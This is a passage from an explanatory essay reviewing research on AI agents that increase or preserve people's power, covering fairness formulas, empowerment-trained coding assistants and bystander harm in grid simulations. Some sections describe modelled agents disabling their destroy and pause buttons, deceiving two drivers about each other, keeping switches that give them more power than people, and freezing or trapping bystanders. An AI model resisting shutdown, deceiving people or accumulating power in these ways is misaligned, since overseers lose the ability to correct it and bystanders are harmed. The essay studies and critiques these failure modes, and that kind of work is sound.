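Some of the axioms are mild. P should depend only on how much power people have, not on who has it, and it should rise when anyone's power rises. People whose power is the same in two situations shouldn't affect which situation ranks higher. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that P must be an increasing function of a sum with one term for each person.

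Under another axiom, the ranking of situations shouldn't change if delay lowers everyone's discounted chances of attaining their goals by the same factor. Individual power is a logarithm, so multiplying every chance by 0.9 lowers everyone's power by the same amount, about 0.3 bits. The only terms that keep every ranking the same after such a shift are those that are proportional to the person's power, grow exponentially with it, or level off as −2^(−ξ × power) does.

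To exclude the first two kinds, Heitzig and Potham require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. They could instead require that some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Another of their axioms, that adding an all-powerful person to the group shouldn't change P, already excludes both kinds. The term −2^(−ξ × power) satisfies this axiom because it approaches zero as power grows, whereas a term that grew without limit would break it. The logarithm outside the sum ensures that when a single person's situation consists of two independent parts, those parts' contributions to P add up.

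If we treat the workshop values as bits of power, the robot picks A when ξ is below about 0.39, C when it is between 0.39 and 1, and B when it is above 1. When ξ is very low, the formula ranks situations almost as a plain sum would, and when ξ is high, it comes close to the worst-off rule. The axioms require only that ξ is positive, so the designer has to choose its value.

The formula can protect a person's last bit of power so strongly that no gain to someone else makes up for its loss. That bit is the difference between being able to choose either of two outcomes for certain and having only one. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. Each contributes 2⁻¹, or ½, to the sum inside the logarithm, so the sum is 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, her contribution rises to 2⁰, or 1. The other person still contributes more than zero, however powerful he becomes, so the sum is above 1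 and P is lower than before.

With ξ at 2, a person with 1 bit contributes ¼, so four such people contribute 1 in total. If one of them falls to 0 bits, she alone contributes 1, so no gain to the other three can offset her loss. In general, when a person loses her last bit, gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who started with 1 bit each cannot offset the loss.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which holds that everyone has some small area of choice that others may not trade away. If a care-home resident can decide only whether her door is open or shut, taking that decision from her leaves her with no control. Giving another resident a hundred new options doesn't compensate her, because she receives none of them.

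However, the formula doesn't quite create a right to keep one's last bit. When ξ is 1, two others can outweigh her loss if each rises from 1 bit to just over 2. When ξ is 2, it takes four people with that same gain. When ξ is 0.5, one person rising from 1 bit to about 2.6 is enough. A designer who wants a right that holds against any number of people would need a separate rule forbidding the agent to take anyone's last bit.

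The formula can also block very large gains to many people, especially when they already have some power. With ξ at 2, a person with 5 bits, meaning she can be sure of attaining any of 32 outcomes, contributes only 1/1,024 to the sum. Giving her unlimited power would therefore reduce the sum by at most 1/1,024, while reducing another person's power from 1 bit to 0 would increase it by ¾. Under this formula, no gain to 768 people with 5 bits each could justify taking another person's last bit.

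The same arithmetic applies to losses smaller than the last bit. If her power falls only from 1 bit to 0.9, no gain to 38 such people can make up for it. A minimal right might justify protecting her last bit, but it doesn't explain this result, because she still has nearly all of her original choice. To see how often this matters, a designer can log the actions that the agent rejects and record how many people each would have helped, by how much, and who would have lost out.

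### Taking turns

Some conflicts disappear if people take turns, but the agent then needs a rule that distinguishes taking turns from one person always having the advantage. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power at each moment, then combine the results over time. Suppose two people share a key, and whoever has it for the day has 4 bits of power while the other has none. The combined value for each day, P, is the same whichever of them has the key, so over two days the agent is indifferent between letting them take turns and letting one person keep it.

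In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, combining each person's power over her lifetime first. With ξ at 2, the remaining parameters at 1 and no discounting, the sum inside the final logarithm is about 2.3 if the two take turns and 4.0 if one always has the key, so the agent prefers turns. They chose to combine across people first mainly for practical reasons, one being that a single number for each moment can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

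*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies fairness over time. It compares two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. The table shows each country's running total, in thousands.

| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum of the lower totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, then the other | 20, 0 | 40, 0 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 | 60 |
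| Both countries every month | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 30, 30 | 40, 40 | 100 |

*Long-term fairness* is checked only at the end, where the plans are equal. *Periodic fairness* is checked at regular intervals, and here a monthly check using the worst-off rule gives 60 and 100. *Anytime fairness* is checked after every step, and *bounded fairness* is checked whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million vaccines. Frequent checks can mislead, because a robot halfway through a delivery round will seem to be neglecting everyone it hasn't reached yet. The interval should therefore be at least as long as a round.

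An agent also needs memory to be fair over time. If it gives doughnuts to children who eat them right away, the room looks the same whoever had the last one, so an agent that sees only the present can't tell whose turn it is. Alamdari and colleagues add a tally of past shares to the state. Their method, FairQCM, also learns more from each training step. It works out what the same step would have been worth with other tallies in memory, and trains the agent on those imagined cases too.

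They tested this in a simulated shop with five customers and one new doughnut per step for 100 steps. The agent chose a customer for each doughnut, which went to waste if that customer wasn't at the counter. FairQCM reached a higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods, including a neural network that had to learn what to store in memory.

In a second test, a simulated bank had to lend equally often to two groups and still make a 10 per cent profit. All the methods reached the profit target, and FairQCM came closest to equal numbers of loans. But the fairness score counts every loan as a benefit, even though borrowers in the simulation lose part of their credit score if they default. A bank could therefore lend equally often to both groups and still leave one with worse credit than before.

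Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, apply the same framework to people with conflicting values. They propose *temporal pluralism*, in which a system acts on different people's values at different times. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of food, and the final score is the product of the counts from all the checks.

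Multiplication rewards variety both early on and in the long run. But if one friend's favourite hasn't come up in the first ten dinners, her count is zero and the whole score stays zero whatever happens later, so the assistant has no reason to make it up to her. The doughnut experiment avoids this by adding 1 to each count before multiplying. Klassen and colleagues report no experiments and leave open which scoring rule suits people best, though they suggest that turn-taking and queuing could guide the choice.

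### How long to remember

Keeping a complete record of past shares can also cause problems. Suppose one person uses a workshop alone for ten days, receiving 1 unit of material a day, and then a newcomer arrives. An agent that counts all past shares and follows the worst-off rule gives all the material to the newcomer for the next ten days. The first person could reasonably object, since there was nobody to share with during the first ten days.

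Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the agent should gradually forget:

memory now = γₚ × previous memory + what the person has just received

The agent remembers everything when γₚ is 1 and considers only the present step when γₚ is 0. At 0.9, the newcomer in the workshop catches up after five days instead of ten. Forgetting also limits the size of the tallies. If nobody can receive more than 1 unit per step, a tally never exceeds 100 when γₚ is 0.99, but it grows for as long as the agent runs when γₚ is 1.

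Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten simulated agents who competed for two items at each step. Two of the agents always valued the items highly, so an allocator that maximised only efficiency would have kept favouring them. With complete tallies, the allocator learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than one with no memory. Allocators with discounted tallies learned to share at every length. A γₚ of 0.9 was enough under Nash welfare, while the worst-off rule needed 0.99, because its reward changes only when the allocator helps whoever has the least.

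The experiment shows that growing tallies make learning harder, but not that an agent has to forget. One version of the memory in *Remembering to Be Fair* subtracts the lowest tally from all the others, so the numbers stay small as long as the shares are roughly equal. Kumar and Yeoh didn't include this version in their comparison.

Kumar and Yeoh also defend forgetting on the grounds that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. This may describe how people judge fairness, but it doesn't mean that someone who went without for a year has lost her claim. With γₚ at 0.99, a missed share counts half as much after 69 steps and about a thousandth as much after 690. Kumar and Yeoh say that a complete memory suits health care and education funding, where the aim is often to correct old disparities. A designer can test a value of γₚ by having the agent neglect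 one simulated person for a while and then measuring how much of the shortfall she recovers.

People may also disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to Alice, who discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.5, and Bob, who discounts it by 0.9. For rewards five steps away, Bob's preferences count about 19 times as much as Alice's. If the agent makes a fresh plan after those five steps, it will weight them equally again and may abandon what it had planned for Bob. To keep to its original plan, it has to remember how much time has passed. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, argues that in general no reward based only on the present state can combine such preferences consistently.

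Recent work on fairness between groups adds that an agent's decisions also affect what it learns. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. If it lends only to groups with an expected repayment rate above 50 per cent, and believes that one group's rate is 40 per cent when it is really 80, it will never lend to that group or discover the mistake. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) warns that most existing fairness measures don't capture how inequities build up in this way. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) requires decisions to be fair at every step, but also considers how they change the population, since an early loan may change people's circumstances so that treating them fairly later costs the bank less.

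## Choosing between preserving people's options and increasing them

Whatever weights a designer gives to different people, the agent also needs a rule about gains. It can lose points for leaving people with fewer options than they would otherwise have had, or it can also earn points for giving them more. Suppose a care robot shares a house with Nora, who has four goals. For each goal, V_on is her chance of reaching it with the robot running, and V_off is her chance with the robot off:

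preserving options: score = −(sum over goals of max(0, V_off − V_on))

increasing options: score = sum over goals of (V_on − V_off)

| What the robot does | Garden | Hot meal | Daughter's call | Shops | Preserving | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same as off) | 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% | **0** | 0 |
| Takes her to the shops | 90% | 50% | 90% | 80% | **0** | 0.70 |
| Runs the whole household | 90% | 95% | 60% | 90% | −0.30 | **0.95** |

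The robot that preserves options has no reason to take Nora to the shops, just as the loss-only agent would leave the oven off. The robot that increases options runs the whole household, but it also answers the phone itself, so Nora misses some of her daughter's calls.

AI safety researchers call an AI *non-obstructive* if people can reach every goal in a chosen range at least as well with it on as with it off. Running the household fails this test because of the phone calls, but the other two behaviours pass. A designer can combine the two scores by rewarding gains but ruling out any behaviour that obstructs a goal, in which case the robot takes Nora to the shops.

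Non-obstruction depends on what people would do, so it covers some kinds of manipulation. If the robot talks Nora into buying the same shoes whatever she originally wanted, her chance of getting any other pair falls. The test doesn't require the robot to obey her or accept correction, but letting her correct it is a practical way to pass, since nobody can check every goal in advance. The designer also has to exclude some goals from the range, such as a burglar's goal of getting into the house.

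### Training agents to increase options

Most work on increasing options uses empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. In 2020, Du and colleagues turned the idea into Assistance via Empowerment, the method that Franzmeyer and colleagues later ran in their two grids.

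Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace that method's simulated random actions with learning from experience. Their program records what the assistant and the person did and which states came later. It then trains neural networks to tell the states that really followed from states picked at random, once with knowledge of the person's action and once without it. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two estimates:

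reward ≈ log₂(chance of the later state, given both actions / chance given the assistant's action alone)

In the earlier example of a woman with a button for each of two doors, suppose she chooses left half the time. If the assistant makes the buttons work, knowing that she pressed left raises the predicted chance that she enters the left room from ½ to 1, so the reward is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the assistant opens a door at random, the chance stays at ½ and the reward is 0. The assistant therefore learns to make the buttons work without learning which room she prefers. Researchers had mostly tried such methods in simple grids and video games.

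*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code, which the programmer accepts before having to repair the one part that rests on a wrong guess. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a choice to make.

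The training program cuts a finished piece of code at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of each *token* (a word or part of a word) after the cut. The program multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation for which the product stays above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η. The assistant learns to write that continuation.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9, and every token after that has a probability of 0.5. The product of the probabilities is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.41 after five. With η at 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to stop after the fourth token. With η at 4, the threshold is about 0.06, so the assistant writes three more tokens.

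Uncertainty about a programmer's next token limits how much writing it can empower her, because the token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than that uncertainty. If the token is nearly certain, writing it gives her almost no influence, so the assistant may as well write it. But a token that is hard to guess doesn't always give her influence. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to the program. The assistant will therefore sometimes stop where there is nothing to decide, but then she only has to type a little more.

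Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants without human ratings, using 4,138 programming-contest questions, each paired with a language model's attempted solution. In the main test, a language model played the programmer on 554 problems. It accepted or rejected each of the assistant's suggestions, then wrote up to 10 tokens of its own. The simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with a small Llama assistant trained with Empower as with the best alternative. The alternatives included models trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens, and untrained models with a length limit.

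They also ran a blinded study with 18 people, who spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants.

| | Empower | Untrained model, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

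People clearly preferred Empower, the quieter assistant, but it is less certain why. Participants deleted less of what they accepted from it, but its suggestions were only about half as long, so this doesn't show that the suggestions were more accurate. The study also compared Empower only with an untrained model, and it used an η of 4 because people in a pilot tended to prefer that setting. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.06, which is low enough that the assistant no longer suggests only obvious text.

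Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that take an action automatically whenever the person would predictably take it. Acting automatically is riskier than suggesting the rest of a line of code, because the programmer can reject the suggestion. A pharmacist who approves 99 prescriptions out of 100 is very predictable, but her approval is required because of the one she rejects. An agent that took over the predictable approvals would need to recognise that prescription itself.

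### Maximising power over the long term

Heitzig and Potham's objective also looks at how power changes over time. Their agent calculates everyone's combined power, P, at each future moment, and then combines the moments:

L = −log₂(expected value of (2^(−ηP₀) + γ × 2^(−ηP₁) + γ² × 2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ)

Here η sets how strongly the agent avoids periods of low power. It is unrelated to the threshold in Empower. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how strongly the agent avoids uncertainty, and γ is the agent's own discount factor. With η and ρ at 1 and no discounting, two moments at 2 bits each give −log₂(¼ + ¼), or 1 bit. A moment at 0 bits followed by one at 4 has the same average but gives about −0.09 bits, so the agent prefers the steady 2 bits.

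The agent maximises L only *softly*, meaning that it usually but not always picks the best action:

chance of an action ∝ 2^(b × long-term power after the action)

If one action leads to 3 bits and another to 2, the agent picks the better one 67 per cent of the time when b is 1 and 97 per cent of the time when b is 5. Heitzig and Potham leave the choice partly to chance because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an agent that maximised it fully could drive those to extremes. But this means the agent sometimes takes a bad action, and if there is a switch that destroys everything, it might flip it. They suggest that the agent could plan as if it were error-prone, so that it stays away from such switches, and then act more reliably than it planned to.

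In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the objective in a small simulated grid. A person wanted to reach a particular square, but a locked door blocked her way and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know which square she wanted and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how she would act for each goal, then learned its own behaviour from her power alone. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. The objective can therefore produce a helpful plan of several steps, but the experiment provides little evidence about conflicts, because there was only one person and nobody would be worse off with the door open.

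The rest of their predictions come from calculations on small invented situations. In one, the robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot tells her which button leads to which task, she can be sure of getting either and has 1 bit of power. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. The robot therefore labels the buttons and commits to following the labels. If it couldn't label them, it would rather choose a task itself, which gives her 0 bits.

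### Asking twice and offering a short menu

Suppose a person wants A or B but gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts only after it has received the same command k times in a row, and starts again if the commands differ. If k is 2, both commands are right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01. The person therefore eventually gets what they wanted in 0.81 / 0.82, or 98.8 per cent, of cases, compared with 90 per cent if the robot acts on a single command. Requiring a third command raises this to 99.9 per cent, but each command takes a step, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes later success worth less.

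| Commands needed | Discounted chance of getting what she wants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | **0.964** |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.941 |

So the robot asks for the command twice before obeying. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham predicted three commands from the same figures, because that calculation didn't discount the final, successful round. The robot would ask more often if it also considered the person's power after the current step, because she keeps her choice for as long as it waits. The calculation also assumes that her mistakes are independent, which is reasonable for slips of the finger. But if she has misread the label on a button, she will give the same wrong command every time, so asking again won't help.

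People's mistakes also limit the menu that the robot offers, as in the earlier example where power peaked at 19 items. If a person is w times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item, she gets it from a menu of k items with probability w / (w + k − 1), and her power is highest at about:

best menu size = (w − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Here ζ (zeta) is the exponent in the formula for individual power. The earlier example used 2 for ζ and 20 for w.

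However, a person with 19 items gets the one she wants only 53 per cent of the time. With 5 items, she would get it 83 per cent of the time, but her measured power would fall from 2.4 bits to 1.8. Her success rate on the menu that maximizes measured power is close to (ζ − 1) / ζ, so a success rate of about 90 per cent requires an exponent ζ near 10, which cuts the menu to two items. An exponent of 2 is too low for choosing a medicine, though it may be acceptable for choosing a film.

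### When more power for people means less control over the agent

Heitzig and Potham also calculate what the robot does about its own off switches. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. Each working button adds one goal to her total, since she may want to use it. Whenever she can pause the robot, she does so with probability 1 per cent. The robot's discount factor is 0.99, and the parameters for aversion to inequality and to dips in power are both set to 1. With these figures, Heitzig and Potham's formulas give the following results. Each is expressed as the constant number of attainable goals that would score the same.

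| Buttons the robot leaves working | If she presses destroy 1% of the time | If she presses destroy 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Pause only | **100.9** | **100.9** |
| Both | 95.6 | 100.7 |

The robot leaves the pause button working because a pause does her little harm. It disables the destroy button because destruction would be permanent, even if she would rarely press it. If she paused the robot more than about one time in eleven, it would disable the pause button too. The more useful the robot estimates itself to be, the stronger its reason to disable both.

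Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot resists only when resisting increases people's power, so it isn't clear that the behaviour is undesirable. Their reply depends on the robot's estimate of its own usefulness being right. In the calculation, the person presses the buttons with fixed probabilities, whatever the robot has been doing. Real people mostly press a destroy button because something has gone wrong, often something the robot's model doesn't include. A robot that treats those presses as random human error will disable the button in the cases where people need it most.

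The objective can also reward the robot for misleading people about each other. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two people, whom we can picture as drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. Each can push ahead or give way. If both push ahead, each has a 1 in 6 chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that driver is certain to succeed and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. If both give way, each has a 3 in 4 chance. Drivers with accurate expectations end up with one pushing ahead and one giving way. But if the robot leads each to expect the other to push ahead, both give way, and their combined power rises from −3.3 bits to −1.8.

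Here again, the paper points out that the deception increases people's power and suggests that this might justify it. It also proposes a penalty on the difference between what people expect others to do and what those others actually do. The penalty seems better, because the example covers only one meeting. Drivers who met on the bridge every day would find out that the robot had misled them and would then have reason to ignore its accurate warnings too.

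A robot that increases people's power may also end up with more power than they have. Suppose it opens a series of boxes full of switches, each controlling some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. It gives people the switches they can read and keeps the others, because handing those over would delay the next box without helping anyone. It uses the switches it kept if it needs them to reach the next box. Heitzig and Potham compare this to an AI system that does research and finds results that only it can understand. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power also grows. But people's measured power then depends on the robot continuing to behave as it does now.

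Their appendix offers a partial remedy, in which the robot assumes that at each step it may stop working or turn into an agent that minimises human power. This gives the robot a reason to avoid making people depend on it. In principle, it also has a reason to leave the destroy button working, although they don't calculate how high the assumed risk would have to be.

An agent that looks far ahead may also take options away from people for the sake of their later power. In the 2025 paper, a person can attain 100 goals, and the robot can give her a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds at most one goal to those she can attain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot gives it to her only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million, and if she already has the pill, the robot may remove it. Few people would object to that, but the same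 reasoning applies to risky things people choose to do, such as riding motorbikes and mountaineering.

### The case for only preserving options

These predictions are a good reason to consider an agent that only preserves options. Such an agent gains nothing from disabling its off switch to remain useful, or from collecting switches on people's behalf. It also needs to know less. Nora's robot would have to predict how its movements affect her, but not judge which improvements to her kitchen would be worth the disruption.

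The drawback is that preserving options means accepting existing deprivation. Suppose Nora has only a 10 per cent chance of getting to the shops because her ramp broke last winter. The ramp would stay broken if the robot were off, so the robot incurs no penalty for leaving it that way, even if it could repair the ramp in ten minutes. A designer could instead use a house with a working ramp as the baseline, but would then have to decide what Nora is entitled to, as with the defaults for measuring harm.

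The "off" baseline also shifts as people come to rely on the agent. Suppose Nora could attain 10 goals by herself when the robot arrived and can attain 14 with its help. After a year without practice, she can attain only 6 alone. If the robot then does something that cuts her to 7 goals, she is still better off than if it were switched off today, even though she can attain 3 fewer than if it had never arrived. An agent judged against today's "off" state therefore gets more freedom to harm people the more it has weakened them. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never arrived avoids this problem, but the agent has to estimate that world, and the estimate gets less reliable over time.

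Heitzig and Potham describe a version of their objective that preserves people's power instead of increasing it. The agent pursues some other task, such as helping its user, but may take an action only if people's expected long-term power is at least what it would be if their power stayed at today's level forever. They warn that constraints of this kind can be impossible to satisfy. If Nora's eyesight is failing, her power may fall whatever the robot does, and then no action is allowed, including doing nothing. The constraint also applies to everyone's combined power, so one person's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas non-obstruction protects each goal separately.

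The combination that sent Nora's robot to the shops looks like the most sensible starting point for most household and office agents. The agent earns some reward for gains, but it may not cause anyone losses to achieve them, and its off switch stays outside its control. The robot could still fill Nora's day with help she doesn't want, because its score is based on her chances of reaching her goals and doesn't count her annoyance.

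### Detecting unwanted help

The simplest sign of unwanted help is how much of it people reject, and the total amount is more revealing than the rejection rate. In the study by Ellis and colleagues, participants rejected more than 90 per cent of suggestions even from the assistant they preferred, so a high rate alone doesn't show that an assistant is unwelcome. The study's averages imply that each participant rejected about 190 suggestions from Empower, or roughly 8,000 characters, compared with about 310 suggestions and 26,000 characters from the other assistant.

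A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the help was useful either. In the simulated tests, an untrained model limited to 10 tokens won acceptance about as often as Empower with two of the three assistant models, but led to fewer correct programs. Ellis and colleagues therefore also score each program by the effort it took:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written) if the program is correct, otherwise 0

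A correct program scores 0.91 if the programmer read 400 suggested tokens and wrote 100, and 0.78 if she had to read 2,000. The weights are guesses about how tiring reading and writing are, and a designer could replace them with measured times.

In a house, people can't reject most help before it happens, so a designer has to check how they respond afterwards. If the robot moves Nora's armchair to widen her path and she moves it back within the hour, the designer should count that as a rejection. People who can't move the chair back can't show their objection this way, so the robot should ask them before making a change they couldn't undo. Designers can also test for unwanted help in a simulation by giving the person a single goal that she can already reach alone, hiding that goal from the agent, and counting how often the agent intervenes.

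None of these counts would show a loss of ability, because someone who has forgotten how to cook will welcome every meal the agent makes. To detect such a loss, the designer needs to record what each person could do before the agent arrived and compare it with what that person can do on days when the agent is off. Each person should agree to those days in advance and be able to end them at any time.

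## Checking what help for one user costs bystanders

Nora had the house to herself, so her robot could increase her options without taking anything from anyone else. In an office or a hospital ward, the user shares rooms, corridors and colleagues' time with other people, and an assistant that secures more of these for its user may leave less for them. Yang and colleagues call the resulting loss *bystander disempowerment*, and define it by comparing two assistants:

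disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The trained assistant has learned to help the user. The reference assistant works in the same place but has not learned to help anyone, and in the experiments it acts at random. The user and the bystander follow the same rules in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant. The formula uses effective empowerment, which is how much the bystander's actual behaviour influences what happens a few steps later. A program estimates this at every step and adds up the estimates, giving later steps slightly less weight.

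Suppose a bystander is equally likely to move in any of four directions or stand still. On an open floor, her choice determines which of five squares she will be on next, so she has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of empowerment one step ahead. If boxes leave her only left and right, three of her five choices keep her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.37 bits. If the assistant freezes her, it falls to 0. Ignoring discounting, ten steps in the open give her a total of 23.2 bits. If the trained assistant leaves her in the open for four steps, between boxes for four and frozen for two, she gets 14.8 bits. Her disempowerment is the difference, 8.4 bits.

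### When trade-offs add up to a loss

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when an assistant disempowers a bystander. They call an action a *local trade-off* if it increases the user's long-term empowerment and reduces the bystander's, each by at least a set amount, compared with what the reference assistant would do in the same situation. For example, an assistant might close a door to keep people out of the user's way, which also cuts the bystander off from the next room. The assistant disempowers the bystander if:

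extra trade-off actions × minimum loss from each > the most she can gain from everything else it does differently

Suppose the trained assistant takes 12 more trade-off actions than the reference assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits from each, or at least 6 bits in total. If the rest of the assistant's behaviour, such as clearing boxes that were also in her way, gives her back at most 4 bits, she ends up at least 2 bits worse off.

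The theorem helps explain how an assistant can harm a bystander without anyone intending it. Training rewards whatever helps the user, so the assistant learns actions that help the user at the bystander's expense along with actions that help both. The theorem also implies that the assistant must take opportunities for harm often, not just have them. But a designer can't use the theorem to determine in advance whether an assistant is safe, because both sides of the inequality depend on what the assistant learns.

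### How often it happened in simulation

To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, earn a reward of 1 for reaching it, and then get a new goal. Each layout starts with the user boxed in, so the assistant has something useful to do.

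The assistant is trained on one of two objectives. Under *empowerment maximisation*, its reward is the user's empowerment, and it has no access to anyone's goals. Under *goal inference*, its reward depends on the user reaching her goal. According to the paper's appendix, the goal-inference assistant observes the user's goal, so wrong guesses about what she wants don't explain the harm it does.

The team generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

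| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives are small enough to be due to chance in the first two rows but not in the last two, although both assistants worked in the same layouts. An assistant that can move only the boxes beside it has few ways to affect anyone, so its objective matters less.

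The two assistants differed most when they could freeze the bystander. The goal-inference assistant repeatedly froze her when she tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and freezing her removed the noise. The other assistant had less reason to freeze her because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that she would move at random. If this explanation is right, the lower rate of 27 per cent depends partly on a crude model of the bystander, and making that model more accurate might bring back the incentive to freeze her.

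Greater capability didn't always increase the harm. With empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant became able to move boxes from a distance. Yang and colleagues think this is because it had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to harm the bystander. It also no longer had a body that could get in her way. With goal inference, the rate fell only from 61 to 58 per cent.

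Yang and colleagues also examined runs from the layouts with the greatest disempowerment, and found a different mechanism at each level of capability:

- The assistant that could only push boxes moved some towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. This happened under empowerment maximisation but not under goal inference.
- The assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. The results varied a lot between training runs, so it didn't always learn to do this.
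- The assistant that could move boxes from a distance left the bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so freeing the bystander didn't help the user.
- The assistant that could freeze people stopped the bystander from moving at all.

### What the rates depend on

The trained assistant counts as disempowering the trapped bystander only because the reference policy is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box in front of her by accident. If the reference assistant did nothing, she would stay in the corner with either assistant, and the measured loss would be zero. The random reference therefore detects some failures to help, but only where random actions might have helped.

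Using a random assistant as the reference also makes it hard to compare the rows of the table. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard for the trained assistant. Some of the apparent benefit of greater capability may come from this lower standard.

The rates don't show how large the losses were, because the definition counts any loss above zero as disempowerment, whether it is a tiny reduction or hours of blocking. Even an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could cause a small loss in about half of the layouts through random variation. Rates between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but a rate of 96 per cent is much harder to explain by chance.

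The experiments also estimate empowerment more crudely than the definition suggests. For each of the bystander's possible first moves, the program simulates three steps, with everyone moving at random after that first move. Suppose an assistant steps into a doorway whenever the bystander approaches. While the assistant is still across the room, the simulation moves it at random, so the bystander's way looks open. Her estimated empowerment drops only once the assistant is close enough to block her. Three steps are also too few to detect a locked door that she will need ten steps later.

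The simulated bystander also never changes her behaviour, and keeps trying to reach a goal even when the assistant is standing on it. A real person might ask the assistant to move, which would reduce the harm, or stop coming to the room, which would make the harm harder to see. The experiments show that an assistant can learn to disempower someone without being told to, but the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real building.

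### Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment

Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in a separate set of 110 layouts, where people must pick up a key before they can earn a reward at their goal. An assistant that considered only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. That rate is far higher than the same objective produced in the main experiment, so the choice of layouts matters.

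The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 affected layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. On average, the bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. In one layout that the team describes in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of help.

As with any plain sum, the user's gain can still make up for the bystander's loss. A rule against every action that disempowers the bystander would prevent this, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

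Equal weights become less practical as the number of people grows. With nine bystanders, the user's empowerment is one of ten equal terms, and few people would pay for an assistant that gave their interests a tenth of the weight. The assistant also needs to know which actions are available to each bystander, and Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports tests of language-model agents doing favours for each other. A harm penalty cut the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of tasks in which agents helped from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

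### Assistants that read, write and make calls

A language-model assistant rarely stands in anyone's way, but it can read a colleague's messages in the user's inbox, take the last slot in a shared calendar or phone a stranger. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user. They identified 118 cases in which involving other people created a risk, and five ways in which those people became involved:

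| How other people become involved | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Several people use one assistant | Friends share an account to split the cost | One reads another's private questions |
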